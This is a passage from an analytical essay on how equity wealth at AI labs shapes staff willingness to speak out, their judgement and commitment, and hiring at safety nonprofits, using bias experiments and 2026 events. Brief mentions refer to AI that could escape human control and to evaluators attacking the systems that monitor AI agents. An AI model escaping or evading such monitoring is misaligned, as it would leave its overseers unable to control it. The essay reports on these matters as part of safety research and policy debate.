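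Coxon's decision to give up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, and it shows that the prospect of lab shares does not silence everyone. It is weaker evidence about people in a different financial position. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, so he may have been able to give up the Anthropic shares without much hardship, whereas Kokotajlo had risked most of his family's wealth. Owning OpenAI shares could also have given Coxon a reason to criticise only Anthropic, but he criticised both companies.

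Other researchers, particularly at Google, have resigned over safety after years in their jobs. Mills presumes that their stock had already vested. Some of them may have reached their conclusions only at the end. But someone who waits to collect their shares before giving a warning has let money delay it. The delay can grow because many companies release more shares every month or quarter after the first vesting date, so there is soon another payment to wait for.

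If shares affect when people resign or criticize their employer publicly, both should become more common just after large vesting dates and opportunities to sell. The end of Anthropic's lock-up will be one such opportunity. A rise in criticism then would be some evidence of this effect, though many people will leave simply because they can afford to.

### Shares that have vested but are hard to sell

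Vested shares that are hard to sell can also make people cautious. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher, Ho, told Fortune (2026) that he was worried about his vested but locked-up equity, which was a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He suspected that most of his former colleagues did not think much about theirs. Ho was talking about the value of his shares, not about being afraid to speak, but someone with so much of their wealth in shares they cannot easily sell has reason to be careful about what they say.

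The company may decide who can sell its shares. A private lab that runs tender offers could leave out a critic, as OpenAI threatened to do in 2024. A stock market listing removes most of this power, because employees can sell to anyone once a lock-up ends.

The other is that criticism could lower the price of the critic's own shares. If the price fell by 1%, someone with the mean Anthropic holding of $44 million would lose $440,000. A single employee's opinion probably has a much smaller effect. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, and Anthropic still listed its shares about ten weeks later. An employee would have more reason to worry about disclosing a specific failure that could delay a model or lead to a government investigation.

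### Keeping the job

Employees can lose their jobs even if their shares are safe. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not know either. That uncertainty alone could make them more careful about speaking up.

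In October OpenAI dismissed three more employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. A lab has good reason to protect such information because a leak could help people attack or copy its models. But a rule against leaks can also deter someone who wants to reveal that a model is dangerous.

Some public critics still work at AI labs. Daniel Ziegler signed the "Right to Warn" letter as a former OpenAI employee and now works at Anthropic, as does Markov. Nanda, the only current employee to sign it by name, is still at Google. These cases suggest that criticising one lab does not end a career in the industry, particularly if a rival is hiring. However, people who left the industry or gave up looking for such jobs would be less visible.

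High pay can even make researchers bolder. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers whose scarce skills give them great power over their employers. Some have negotiated favourable vesting schedules, which can reduce what they would lose by leaving, and their companies let them post fairly freely online. Researchers whom other labs would quickly hire have little reason to fear dismissal, but the same is not true of recruiters, junior engineers, or people whose right to live in the country depends on the job.

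The Anthropic employee who thought his shares had little effect on him believed that friends and status mattered far more. Leaving a lab, as Bengio urged, removes the risk of being fired but not the wish to stay on good terms with former colleagues. Nonprofit staff face pressure too, since they may hesitate to offend donors who own lab shares.

### Staff who spoke publicly in 2026

Many employees of AI companies spoke out in 2026. In March, according to Fortune, nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous lethal weapons. They were asking their companies to turn down government business, and some of them presumably owned shares.

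In July, a larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow the development of advanced AI (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A saved copy of the list from 28 July contains 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324.

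Anthropic's 533 signers were equal to about a tenth of the 5,300 people it employed in November. Coxon and Carlsmith signed by name, as did Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi also quotes OpenAI's own statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

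With that support from their leaders, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI could sign without defying their employers. The petition shows that hundreds of people with a financial interest in AI were willing to say publicly that its development might have to slow down, but it is not good evidence that they would criticise their own company. Almost a quarter of the signers still withheld their names. Some may have been worried about their managers, and others about harassment from strangers or attention from the government.

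Protests inside the labs went further. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development, after some researchers had openly criticised it. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company ultimately based its positions on its own observations of its technology. Growing public hostility to AI may also have persuaded executives that they could no longer avoid regulation.

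After Coxon resigned, several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. Their support is particularly useful evidence because they were agreeing with a critic of their employer two months before its shares were listed. It is not clear how much equity any of them had.

More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) in November for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it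 might hold back even when this cost it money.

Axios did not name any of these people, though it quoted others by name who had given public warnings. One was Anthropic's alignment lead, who warned that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. But he was quoting an essay by his own chief executive, so agreeing with it carried little risk.

| | What people said | Named | Anonymous |
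|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, June 2024 | AI companies' agreements prevent staff from warning the public | 7 | 6 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The government should help prepare ways to slow AI development | 867 | 267 |
| Interviews reported by Mills, November 2026 | Many employees think the most powerful internal models are unsafe to release | 0 | More than 24 |

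People were most willing to give their names when their employer agreed with them. The comparison is rough, because the November sources were describing confidential work to a journalist, which most employees would want to do anonymously whatever they were paid. The sources might have been protecting their jobs, their shares or both. The article appeared five days after Anthropic's listing, when its employees still could not sell most of their shares. Any Anthropic shareholders among the sources were therefore willing to risk a fall in the price, as long as they stayed anonymous.

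### How many people kept quiet

It's impossible to tell from public cases how many people kept quiet, because nobody knows how many had something to say. Suppose newspapers report that ten employees of a lab have publicly criticised it. Those ten could be nearly all of the employees who were seriously worried, if there were twelve, or only 1% of them, if there were a thousand.

A rise in the number of critics does not answer the question either. Suppose that 100 people were worried in 2024 and 10% of them spoke publicly, while 1,000 were worried in 2026 and 5% spoke. The number of critics would have risen from 10 to 50, although each worried person had become half as likely to speak. Something like this could have happened, because the labs grew quickly between those years and their models became more alarming. Or people may have become more willing to speak as they saw others do it.

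Hundreds of former OpenAI employees had promised not to criticise the company or mention the promise. Before May 2024, their silence could easily have misled an outsider into thinking that most former employees had left on good terms, as some probably had.

A survey would be more informative if employees trusted it. Randomised response is a statistical method for questions that people are afraid to answer honestly. Researchers could ask lab employees whether they had ever kept a safety concern from the public for fear of losing shares. Each person would toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it landed heads, and tell the truth if it landed tails. Nobody could then tell for certain whether a person who answered "yes" had kept a concern from the public.

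If 600 out of 1,000 employees answered "yes", about 500 of them would have done so because of the coin. The other 100 would be truthful answers from the 500 or so people whose coin landed tails, which suggests that about 20% of all employees had kept quiet for this reason. The margin of error would be about six percentage points. Researchers could ask other groups of employees the same question about contracts and about dismissal, to compare the three pressures. Even if everyone answered honestly, the survey would miss people whose shares had influenced them without their noticing, because they would not think they had a concern to report.

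## Does wealth change judgement and commitment?

People cannot report a bias they have not noticed, but an experiment can reveal it. Researchers can decide at random who benefits from a particular answer, give everyone the same evidence, and see whether the people who benefit give that answer more often. The researchers can also ask for an answer in private and pay for accuracy. Someone who still gives the convenient answer, and loses money by doing so, probably believes it.

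### Bias in private judgements

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed several experiments of this kind that they ran with colleagues in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*. Students played the two sides of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps. Before negotiating, they guessed how much a judge had awarded, and a guess within $5,000 earned a $1 bonus. Their opponents never saw the guesses, so exaggerating could not help them in the negotiation. The students playing the motorcyclist still guessed about $14,500 more, on average, than those playing the driver.

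In a later version with 94 pairs, some students learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only afterwards. The two sides' guesses differed by $18,555 in the first group and $6,936 in the second. In the first group 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second, although delay cost both sides money. Students who knew their side seem to have read the file giving more weight to whatever helped it. Warning students about the bias did not help, because they tended to assume that it affected only their opponents. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut failures to settle from 35% to 4%.

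Babcock and Loewenstein also studied real pay negotiations in Pennsylvania. Teachers' unions and school boards named different neighbouring districts as fair comparisons, and the districts the unions chose paid teachers more. This is weaker evidence of honest bias, because experienced negotiators may pick favourable comparisons as a tactic. The lawsuit experiments are closer to the position of a safety tester, who knows which company's shares they own before seeing the test results.

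Professional training may not fully protect people from bias towards a client. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half of the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

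These auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But the cases were hypothetical and nobody paid them for accuracy. Some may have knowingly given the answer they thought a company's auditor would give, so this experiment does not separate honest bias from deliberate choice.

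Moore and his co-authors ran two laboratory experiments, with 112 members of the public in each. A buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a company, each with an agent to advise them. Each agent also gave a valuation that only the experimenters saw, and earned $3 if it came within $3 million of the figure chosen by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

| Average private valuation | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Expert panel |
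|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment that varied agents' pay | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $14 million |
| Experiment that varied how well agents knew their clients | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $14 million |

The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, while Moore and colleagues put the actual increase at $2.9 million.

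The size of the agents' financial stake made no significant difference to their private valuations. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped that a satisfied client would reward them afterwards. Being on one side was enough to bias agents towards their client, even on a flat fee. In the second experiment, it also made no significant difference whether agents had chatted with their clients or never met them.

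This gives some support to the Anthropic employee who thought that his friends and status influenced him more than his shares did. It also suggests that a tester who refuses equity would still tend to favour their employer. But the pay experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six combinations of role and pay, and the price-linked scheme paid 50 cents for each $1 million. A study that small could easily miss a real effect, and it provides almost no evidence about the effect of a $10 million stake.

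An experiment also lasts an hour or so, whereas a lab employee may make thousands of small judgements over several years. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not realise how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. If each judgement is only slightly biased, an honest person may never notice that something is wrong.

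### Industry money and published research

Medical research involves much larger sums, but its results are harder to interpret. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Manufacturer-sponsored trials of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than other trials to report that the treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If half of the other trials reported that the treatment worked, about 64% of sponsored trials would.

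An earlier version of the review, which covered 48 papers, also found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. The 2017 estimate for harms was too uncertain to confirm this.

The Cochrane figures could reflect deliberate choices. A company can test only its most promising drugs, compare them with a weak alternative, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The published results would then favour the company even if every researcher had judged the evidence fairly. An AI lab could similarly choose tests that it expects its model to pass.

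A 2017 study of 195 drug trials looked at the lead researchers' own financial ties, which makes it closer to the case of a researcher who owns shares. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites it among the reasons to worry about similar conflicts in research on language and AI. Lead researchers had ties to the drug's maker in 76% of the trials with positive results and 49% of those with negative results. The association remained after the study controlled for who funded the trial. But companies may seek out researchers who already believe in their products, and the ties included fees and travel as well as shares.

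Money can also affect which questions researchers study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had industry ties through funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those papers did not disclose them. Papers with these ties tended to focus on topics other than the effects of platform-wide features. A body of research can mislead in this way even if every paper in it is accurate. If owning shares drew a lab's safety staff towards work that helps release the next model, a reviewer who checked only whether their results were correct would not notice.

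### What AI researchers in industry think about risk

Two recent surveys compare AI researchers in companies with those elsewhere. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But 9% of them named jobs as their greatest worry, compared with 7% at universities. Similar proportions in every sector thought that most people do not understand the potential risks.

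The second survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), was much smaller, but it directly asked its 111 experts whether people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. On a scale where 5 meant strong agreement, people in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. At most 18 respondents worked in industry, so chance could easily explain the gap between them and the academics. Industry respondents were less inclined than academics to say that safety work wastes time.

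The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to be due to chance, but most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship for people already interested in the subject. Neither survey included questions about pay or shares, or tracked respondents from one job to another, so they cannot show whether working for a company makes people less worried or whether less worried people go to work for companies.

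### When pay crowds out the wish to do good

Wealth might also weaken someone's commitment without changing what they believe about the risks. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood, because people would stop thinking of donation as a gift. Economists call this crowding out. It concerns people who are already doing the work, whereas the Ugandan recruitment leaflets changed who applied.

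In a simple version of the theory, an unpaid person has motivation *a*, which comes entirely from wanting to help. Payment adds *bw*, where *w* is the amount and *b* is how strongly the person responds to money, but reduces the wish to help by a fixed amount *k*. A paid person's motivation is therefore *a* − *k* + *bw*. Payment lowers motivation if *w* is below *k*/*b* and raises it if *w* is above *k*/*b*. Well-paid people may therefore work harder than volunteers while caring less about the cause, and their employer would find this out only if the pay stopped.

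An experiment that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000 fits this model. Israeli school students went door to door in pairs to collect money for charity. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels. Pairs the researchers promised a bonus worth 1% of what they collected averaged 154 shekels, and those promised 10% averaged 219.

Other experiments help show when crowding out occurs. In 1999 the psychologists Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments, most of which measured how long people continued with a task after the reward ended. People who had expected a reward for an interesting task tended to spend less time on it afterwards. Unexpected rewards did not have this effect, and praise often increased people's interest. Dan Ariely and colleagues reported in 2009 that payment made people work harder for a charity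 when nobody was watching, but not when others could see them, apparently because payment made their effort look less generous.

Pay at a frontier lab is much larger than the rewards in these experiments, and it does not depend on completing one particular task. Most of the experiments also compare payment with no payment, whereas safety researchers at nonprofits already earned a salary. The results of Ariely and colleagues may be the most relevant, because a well-paid researcher can no longer show commitment by accepting lower pay. Someone who liked being seen to make a sacrifice might then lose part of their reason for doing the work.

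Donating some of the pay may keep it from weakening commitment. In a Swedish experiment published in 2008, 52% of women agreed to become blood donors without payment, but only 30% did when offered about $7. When women could give the $7 to charity, 53% agreed. Payment had no significant effect on men. A lab's donation match might preserve commitment in a similar way, although employees keep far more than $7.

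### OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Over the next few days, 738 of about 770 employees signed a letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

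The employees had a strong financial reason to sign. The investment firm Thrive Capital was due to lead a tender offer to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Someone whose shares had been worth $1 million at the earlier price might sell them for about $3 million if Altman returned, but might get very little if most of the staff left. *Business Insider* later reported that long-serving employees, who had the most money at stake, had drafted the letter. The sale went ahead after Altman's return.

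But employees had other good reasons to sign. The directors gave them almost no explanation, and Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive the directors appointed, said they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Employees therefore had no warning of danger to weigh against their shares. Many admired Altman or feared that years of their work would be lost. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later said staff had heard that the company would collapse unless he came back, and that some feared he would retaliate against anyone who opposed him. Refusing to sign also became awkward once most people had signed.

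Ilya Sutskever voted for the dismissal as a director, but later also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in it. As a co-founder he presumably had a great deal of money at stake, but he knew this when he voted. Fear that the company would fall apart seems to explain his change of mind better, although a collapse would also have destroyed the value of his shares.

Recent recruits are a partial test of the financial explanation. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so at least 395 of the 770 had joined since then. Even if all 32 people who did not sign were recent recruits, more than 360 recent recruits signed, and few of them can have had many shares ready to sell. The pending sale therefore cannot be the main reason a large part of the staff signed. However, their jobs and future shares depended on OpenAI surviving, although Microsoft had offered to hire them at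 matching pay.

Money, loyalty and fear that the company would collapse all gave staff reason to want Altman back, so the letter does not show which mattered most. The letter would be better evidence about the influence of wealth if the directors had said that a model was dangerous and staff had still sided with Altman.

The dispute did show that employees can defeat a board that has the legal power to put its mission first. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that Anthropic's founders and employees could similarly join forces against its Long-Term Benefit Trust in a dispute over delaying a model. Dissolving the trust would require the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders.

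### Anthropic's culture as it grew

Nine days after Anthropic's listing, Nolan reported in *Fortune* that the company had at times struggled to preserve its concern for safety as its staff grew to more than 5,000. Most of its early employees had come from AI safety, and many from effective altruism. Nolan's sources were three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Five people cannot represent a staff of thousands, and former employees may be more critical than current ones, though current employees have more reason to keep criticism to themselves.

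Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of building AI that puts safety and people at the centre. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He thinks many of his peers regard it as the most dangerous lab. Adler now helps run Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. His criticism is mainly about what Anthropic is building and whom it speaks for. He did not work there, so he is a weaker source on how its employees have changed.

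Other critics also focused on the company's plans. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a joint statement against Anthropic. The signatories accused the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, and Jacob Coxon spoke to them.

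Some academics expect the money itself to matter. Tallarita told NPR that employees' large shareholdings could influence how they approach safety. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought that so many new multimillionaires would inflate egos and make people feel that more was at stake. Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and that the money it had raised strengthened its resolve. All three were making predictions, so their comments are not evidence that wealth has already changed anyone.

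*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes the company before its staff were rich. Vendrov had a junior job there from October 2022 to May 2023, when about forty people worked in a cramped office. A recruiter asked whether he would pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and he was not sure whether the job depended on saying yes. When the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder objected that they were not there to get rich and should serve rice and beans instead.

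But people's motives were mixed even then. When someone at lunch said they were all there because they feared a catastrophe, one of Vendrov's teammates answered that some of them just wanted to build interesting technology. Vendrov also noticed that the company was pursuing uses such as automated customer support to earn revenue, raise money and train larger models. He wrote almost all of this from memory more than three years later, and says he remembers emotional moments best.

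### Growth, competition and honest changes of mind

A company's culture can change a great deal through hiring, even if no individual employee changes. If, for example, 80% of Anthropic's first 900 employees put safety before everything else and 40% of the next 4,400 did, the proportion for the whole company would fall from 80% to 47%. Amodei's reported doubts about why newer employees were joining fit this explanation, and so does his effort to preserve the culture. Fortune (2026) reports that he spends a third or more of his time on it and tries to be completely open with staff about the company's problems.

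New recruits cannot fully explain any loss of caution, however. Critics mostly object to decisions about how fast to build more powerful models, and the founders have the final say on these. The founders have been there from the start and have the largest fortunes. If they have become less cautious, the cause must be wealth, competition, new evidence or something else that affected people already there.

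Competition is a strong candidate explanation, since Vendrov describes commercial pressure when the shares were worth a tiny fraction of their present value. A lab that falls behind may lose customers, investors and influence over how others behave, whether or not its leaders own shares. Altman told a conference in November 2026 that the race between the labs was bad and that more caution was needed. He may be right about the pressure, but he runs one of the competing labs, so it also suits him to blame competition.

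Anthropic has sometimes accepted a commercial cost. Mills points out that it lost government contracts when it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and that it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks and cyberdefence. Neither decision clearly reduced its revenue in the end, and after the dispute with the military its Claude app became the most popular in American app stores. These choices are evidence against the idea that the company will do anything for money, but don't show how it would behave if caution were certain to be expensive.

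People may also have changed their minds for good reasons. Someone who joined in 2021 has since seen several generations of models and could sincerely conclude that careful companies should stay at the frontier. Vendrov's account shows why such a change is hard to interpret. He doubted that Anthropic's research would work on more powerful systems, but he could not win an argument with his brilliant colleagues, so he put his doubts aside. He may have been learning from people who knew more than he did or giving in to social pressure, and the two would have felt much the same to him.

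Some insiders have become more alarmed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chief executives of frontier labs also called for a slowdown. If wealth simply made people complacent, these people would be among the least likely to say such things. But people can believe a technology is dangerous and still build it, and a speaker who calls for every company to slow down together gives up less than one who slows down alone.

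Growth and competition are the better-supported explanations for what *Fortune* describes. Both were under way before most employees had much money, and neither explanation relies on unusual psychology. Wealth could still have made things worse, particularly among the founders and early staff, but nobody has published data that would isolate its effect.

Anthropic could measure whether wealth changes judgement, because employees who joined a few months apart can hold shares worth very different amounts. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, including their new investment, and at $183 billion that September. If two recruits received grants of equal dollar value at those valuations, the earlier one got roughly three times as many shares. The company could ask both groups to judge the same ambiguous test results, naming the model's developer in only half of the cases.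 If only the richer group became more lenient on learning that the model was Anthropic's, their shares would be the most likely reason, although their few extra months at the company might also contribute.

### Enough money to leave

Wealth can also make it easier to act on a conviction. The typical Anthropic employee held a little more than $10 million in shares at the offer price. If tax took 40% of that and the remaining $6 million earned 3% a year after inflation, it would produce $180,000 a year, about what senior staff at safety nonprofits usually earn. Once the shares had vested and the lock-up had ended, the employee could live on that income and work for a nonprofit without pay.

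Research on inheritances suggests that some people will use this freedom. Using American tax records from the 1980s, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen found that people who had inherited more than $150,000 were about four times as likely to stop working as those who had inherited less than $25,000. But most heirs kept their jobs. A later study found that Swedish lottery winners' earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize each year. At that rate, $6 million would reduce someone's earnings by about $60,000 a year, a small part of a lab researcher's pay. This estimate is rough because most prizes in the study were far smaller.

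On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether staff would now leave. This will be hard to answer before 2027, when staff can sell most of their shares. The effect on safety will depend on who leaves. If the most worried researchers leave to start nonprofits or join outside evaluators, those organisations will gain experienced people who do not need a high salary, but the lab will have fewer cautious staff. If the people who leave came mainly for the money, the remaining staff may be more committed on average.

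A worried employee's decision to stay also reveals more about their motives if they are wealthy. A researcher with a mortgage and no savings may stay because they need the salary, but someone with $6 million in the bank probably stays because they believe the work is useful, enjoy the job and its status, or are waiting for more shares to vest.

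## What lab wealth does to nonprofits and government bodies

High pay at AI labs makes it harder for nonprofits and government bodies that work on AI safety to hire researchers. Many of these organisations may also soon receive donations from lab employees. The donations could pay for more staff, but could also leave some organisations dependent on people whose employers they are supposed to check.

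### What similar jobs pay in 2026

The gap in cash salaries is much smaller than the gap in total pay, and at one nonprofit it has disappeared. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), a job advertisement from June, listed a base salary of $350,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) listed a range of $295,000 to $445,000. Both companies also give shares. *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, listed $285,548 to $503,116, with a maximum above both companies' figures. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* listed $402,048 to $578,583 for people who can reconstruct a cyberattack.

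The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, pays far less. In 2025 it advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000, or about $86,000 to $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound. About half of the top figure was an allowance for technical skills, because ordinary civil service salaries are lower. Redwood Research does not list salaries on its careers page, but anonymous critics put its engineers' pay at $150,000 to $250,000 in 2023.

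| Employer and job | Advertised base salary | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment researcher (June 2026) | $350,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, misalignment researcher (April 2026) | $295,000–$445,000 | Yes |
| METR, researcher (March 2026) | $285,548–$503,116 | No |
| METR, cyberforensics investigator (August 2026) | $402,048–$578,583 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, researcher (2025) | £65,000–£145,000 | No |

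METR has raised its pay quickly. In 2024 it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. In early 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listed a range of $250,000 to $450,000, and METR soon raised the minimum to $285,000. METR tells applicants on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs", which few nonprofits could say. Its current minimum for researchers is more than $100,000 above the $178,000 that Kidd found was usual for senior nonprofit staff in 2023.

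### Why a nonprofit cannot match the shares

If a mid-level lab researcher receives about $1 million a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and $350,000 of it is salary, shares and bonuses make up about two-thirds of the total. A charity has no shares to give. It can pay extra cash instead, but cash doesn't gain value when the lab does well, as shares can.

Suppose a lab offers a researcher $350,000 a year and shares worth $800,000 that vest over four years. At the current share price, the package is worth $550,000 a year, which a well-funded nonprofit could pay in cash. If the share price quadruples, the researcher at the lab receives $1.15 million a year. If the shares become worthless, the researcher at the nonprofit is $200,000 a year better off. A cautious candidate might prefer the cash, but one who has watched Anthropic's early employees become rich may expect the shares to rise and so think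 the nonprofit's offer much worse.

A nonprofit could promise its researchers a bonus that rises with a lab's share price, but to be sure it could pay, it would have to own the lab's shares or another asset that rises in value with them. The researchers would then have the same financial interest as the lab's employees, which would defeat the purpose of an independent evaluator.

Paying everyone what a successful shareholder earns would also be very expensive. METR names 25 technical staff on its website. If each earned the middle of its usual range for researchers, their salaries would total $9.9 million a year. At $1.15 million each, the total would be $28.8 million. American nonprofits also owe a 21% tax on pay above $1 million, which would add $31,500 per person. A nonprofit has to raise all of this money from donors, whereas a lab can issue shares without spending cash, because the cost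 falls on its other shareholders.

METR offers access and independence instead. It places investigators inside frontier labs for up to several weeks, usually with a few colleagues, to examine incidents and attack the systems that monitor AI agents. They report their findings to company boards, governments and the public. Someone who wants to learn how several labs work and be able to tell outsiders about it might prefer this to a job at a single lab.

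METR also has an advantage in hiring foreign researchers. It says it can probably sponsor an H-1B work visa outside the annual limit, under an exemption that American law gives to nonprofit research organisations. Labs normally have to enter their candidates in a lottery. A government institute can offer a secure pension and direct influence on policy, but these don't help staff buy a house in central London.

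### Who moves between labs, nonprofits and governments

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many safety researchers move each way. The best-known cases go in several directions. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later founded METR, where the economist Tom Cunningham now works after leaving OpenAI in 2025. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind and became chief scientist of the UK institute. Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and later joined Anthropic.

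Of four researchers who wrote about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, one, Joe Carlsmith, went to Anthropic. The other three chose nonprofits. Tom Davidson joined Forethought, Lukas Finnveden joined Redwood, and Ajeya Cotra is now at METR. Four people are too few to establish a trend, but some experienced researchers still choose employers that cannot give them shares.

A government body can also lose staff to organisations other than labs. According to Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, alignment researchers from the UK institute founded Resolution in 2026 to work on making superintelligence safe. They may have wanted better pay, more freedom or a different research plan. Nonprofits that pay like labs could also draw people from poorer nonprofits. METR now lists Ryan Greenblatt, long a leading researcher at Redwood, among its technical staff, though he may have had reasons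 other than money.

Carlsmith feared that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. If it does, outside bodies may have nobody equally qualified to notice a mistake that its staff share. He did see some benefit in having many colleagues with the same concerns. He also pointed out that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic should ask what its staff would be doing instead. Some would presumably be running nonprofits or advising governments.

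These moves matter much more to the smaller employer. If 25 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees moved to METR, Anthropic would lose less than 0.5% of its staff and METR would double its technical team. A single resignation would shrink METR's current technical team by 4%. Anthropic also recruits where nonprofits look for staff. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

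Lab pay does not explain all the unfilled jobs at nonprofits. In 2026 two EA Forum members described interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety and seven people who ran or recruited for its organisations. One organisation had received 670 applications for one job. One candidate had gone through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers said they would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former officials were too rigid for AI safety.

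Many of these candidates were not choosing between a nonprofit and a lab. Some had left well-paid jobs while supporting families, so they were already willing to earn less. A nonprofit could hire more of them without raising salaries by deciding faster and learning to judge experience from other fields. That would help more with managers, lawyers and communications staff than with specialists who can examine a frontier model, whom the labs also want.

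Anthropic's listing could eventually bring specialists back, because many employees will no longer need a high salary once the lock-up ends. If they join an evaluator while they still own Anthropic shares, the evaluator will have to decide what they may work on.

### How much money may arrive

In March 2026 a researcher who advises donors estimated on LessWrong that about $100 billion of Anthropic wealth, or a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion, would go to longtermist causes. These causes aim to protect humanity's long-term future and include AI safety. The researcher called the underlying numbers quick guesses and said it was impossible to overstate how rough they were.

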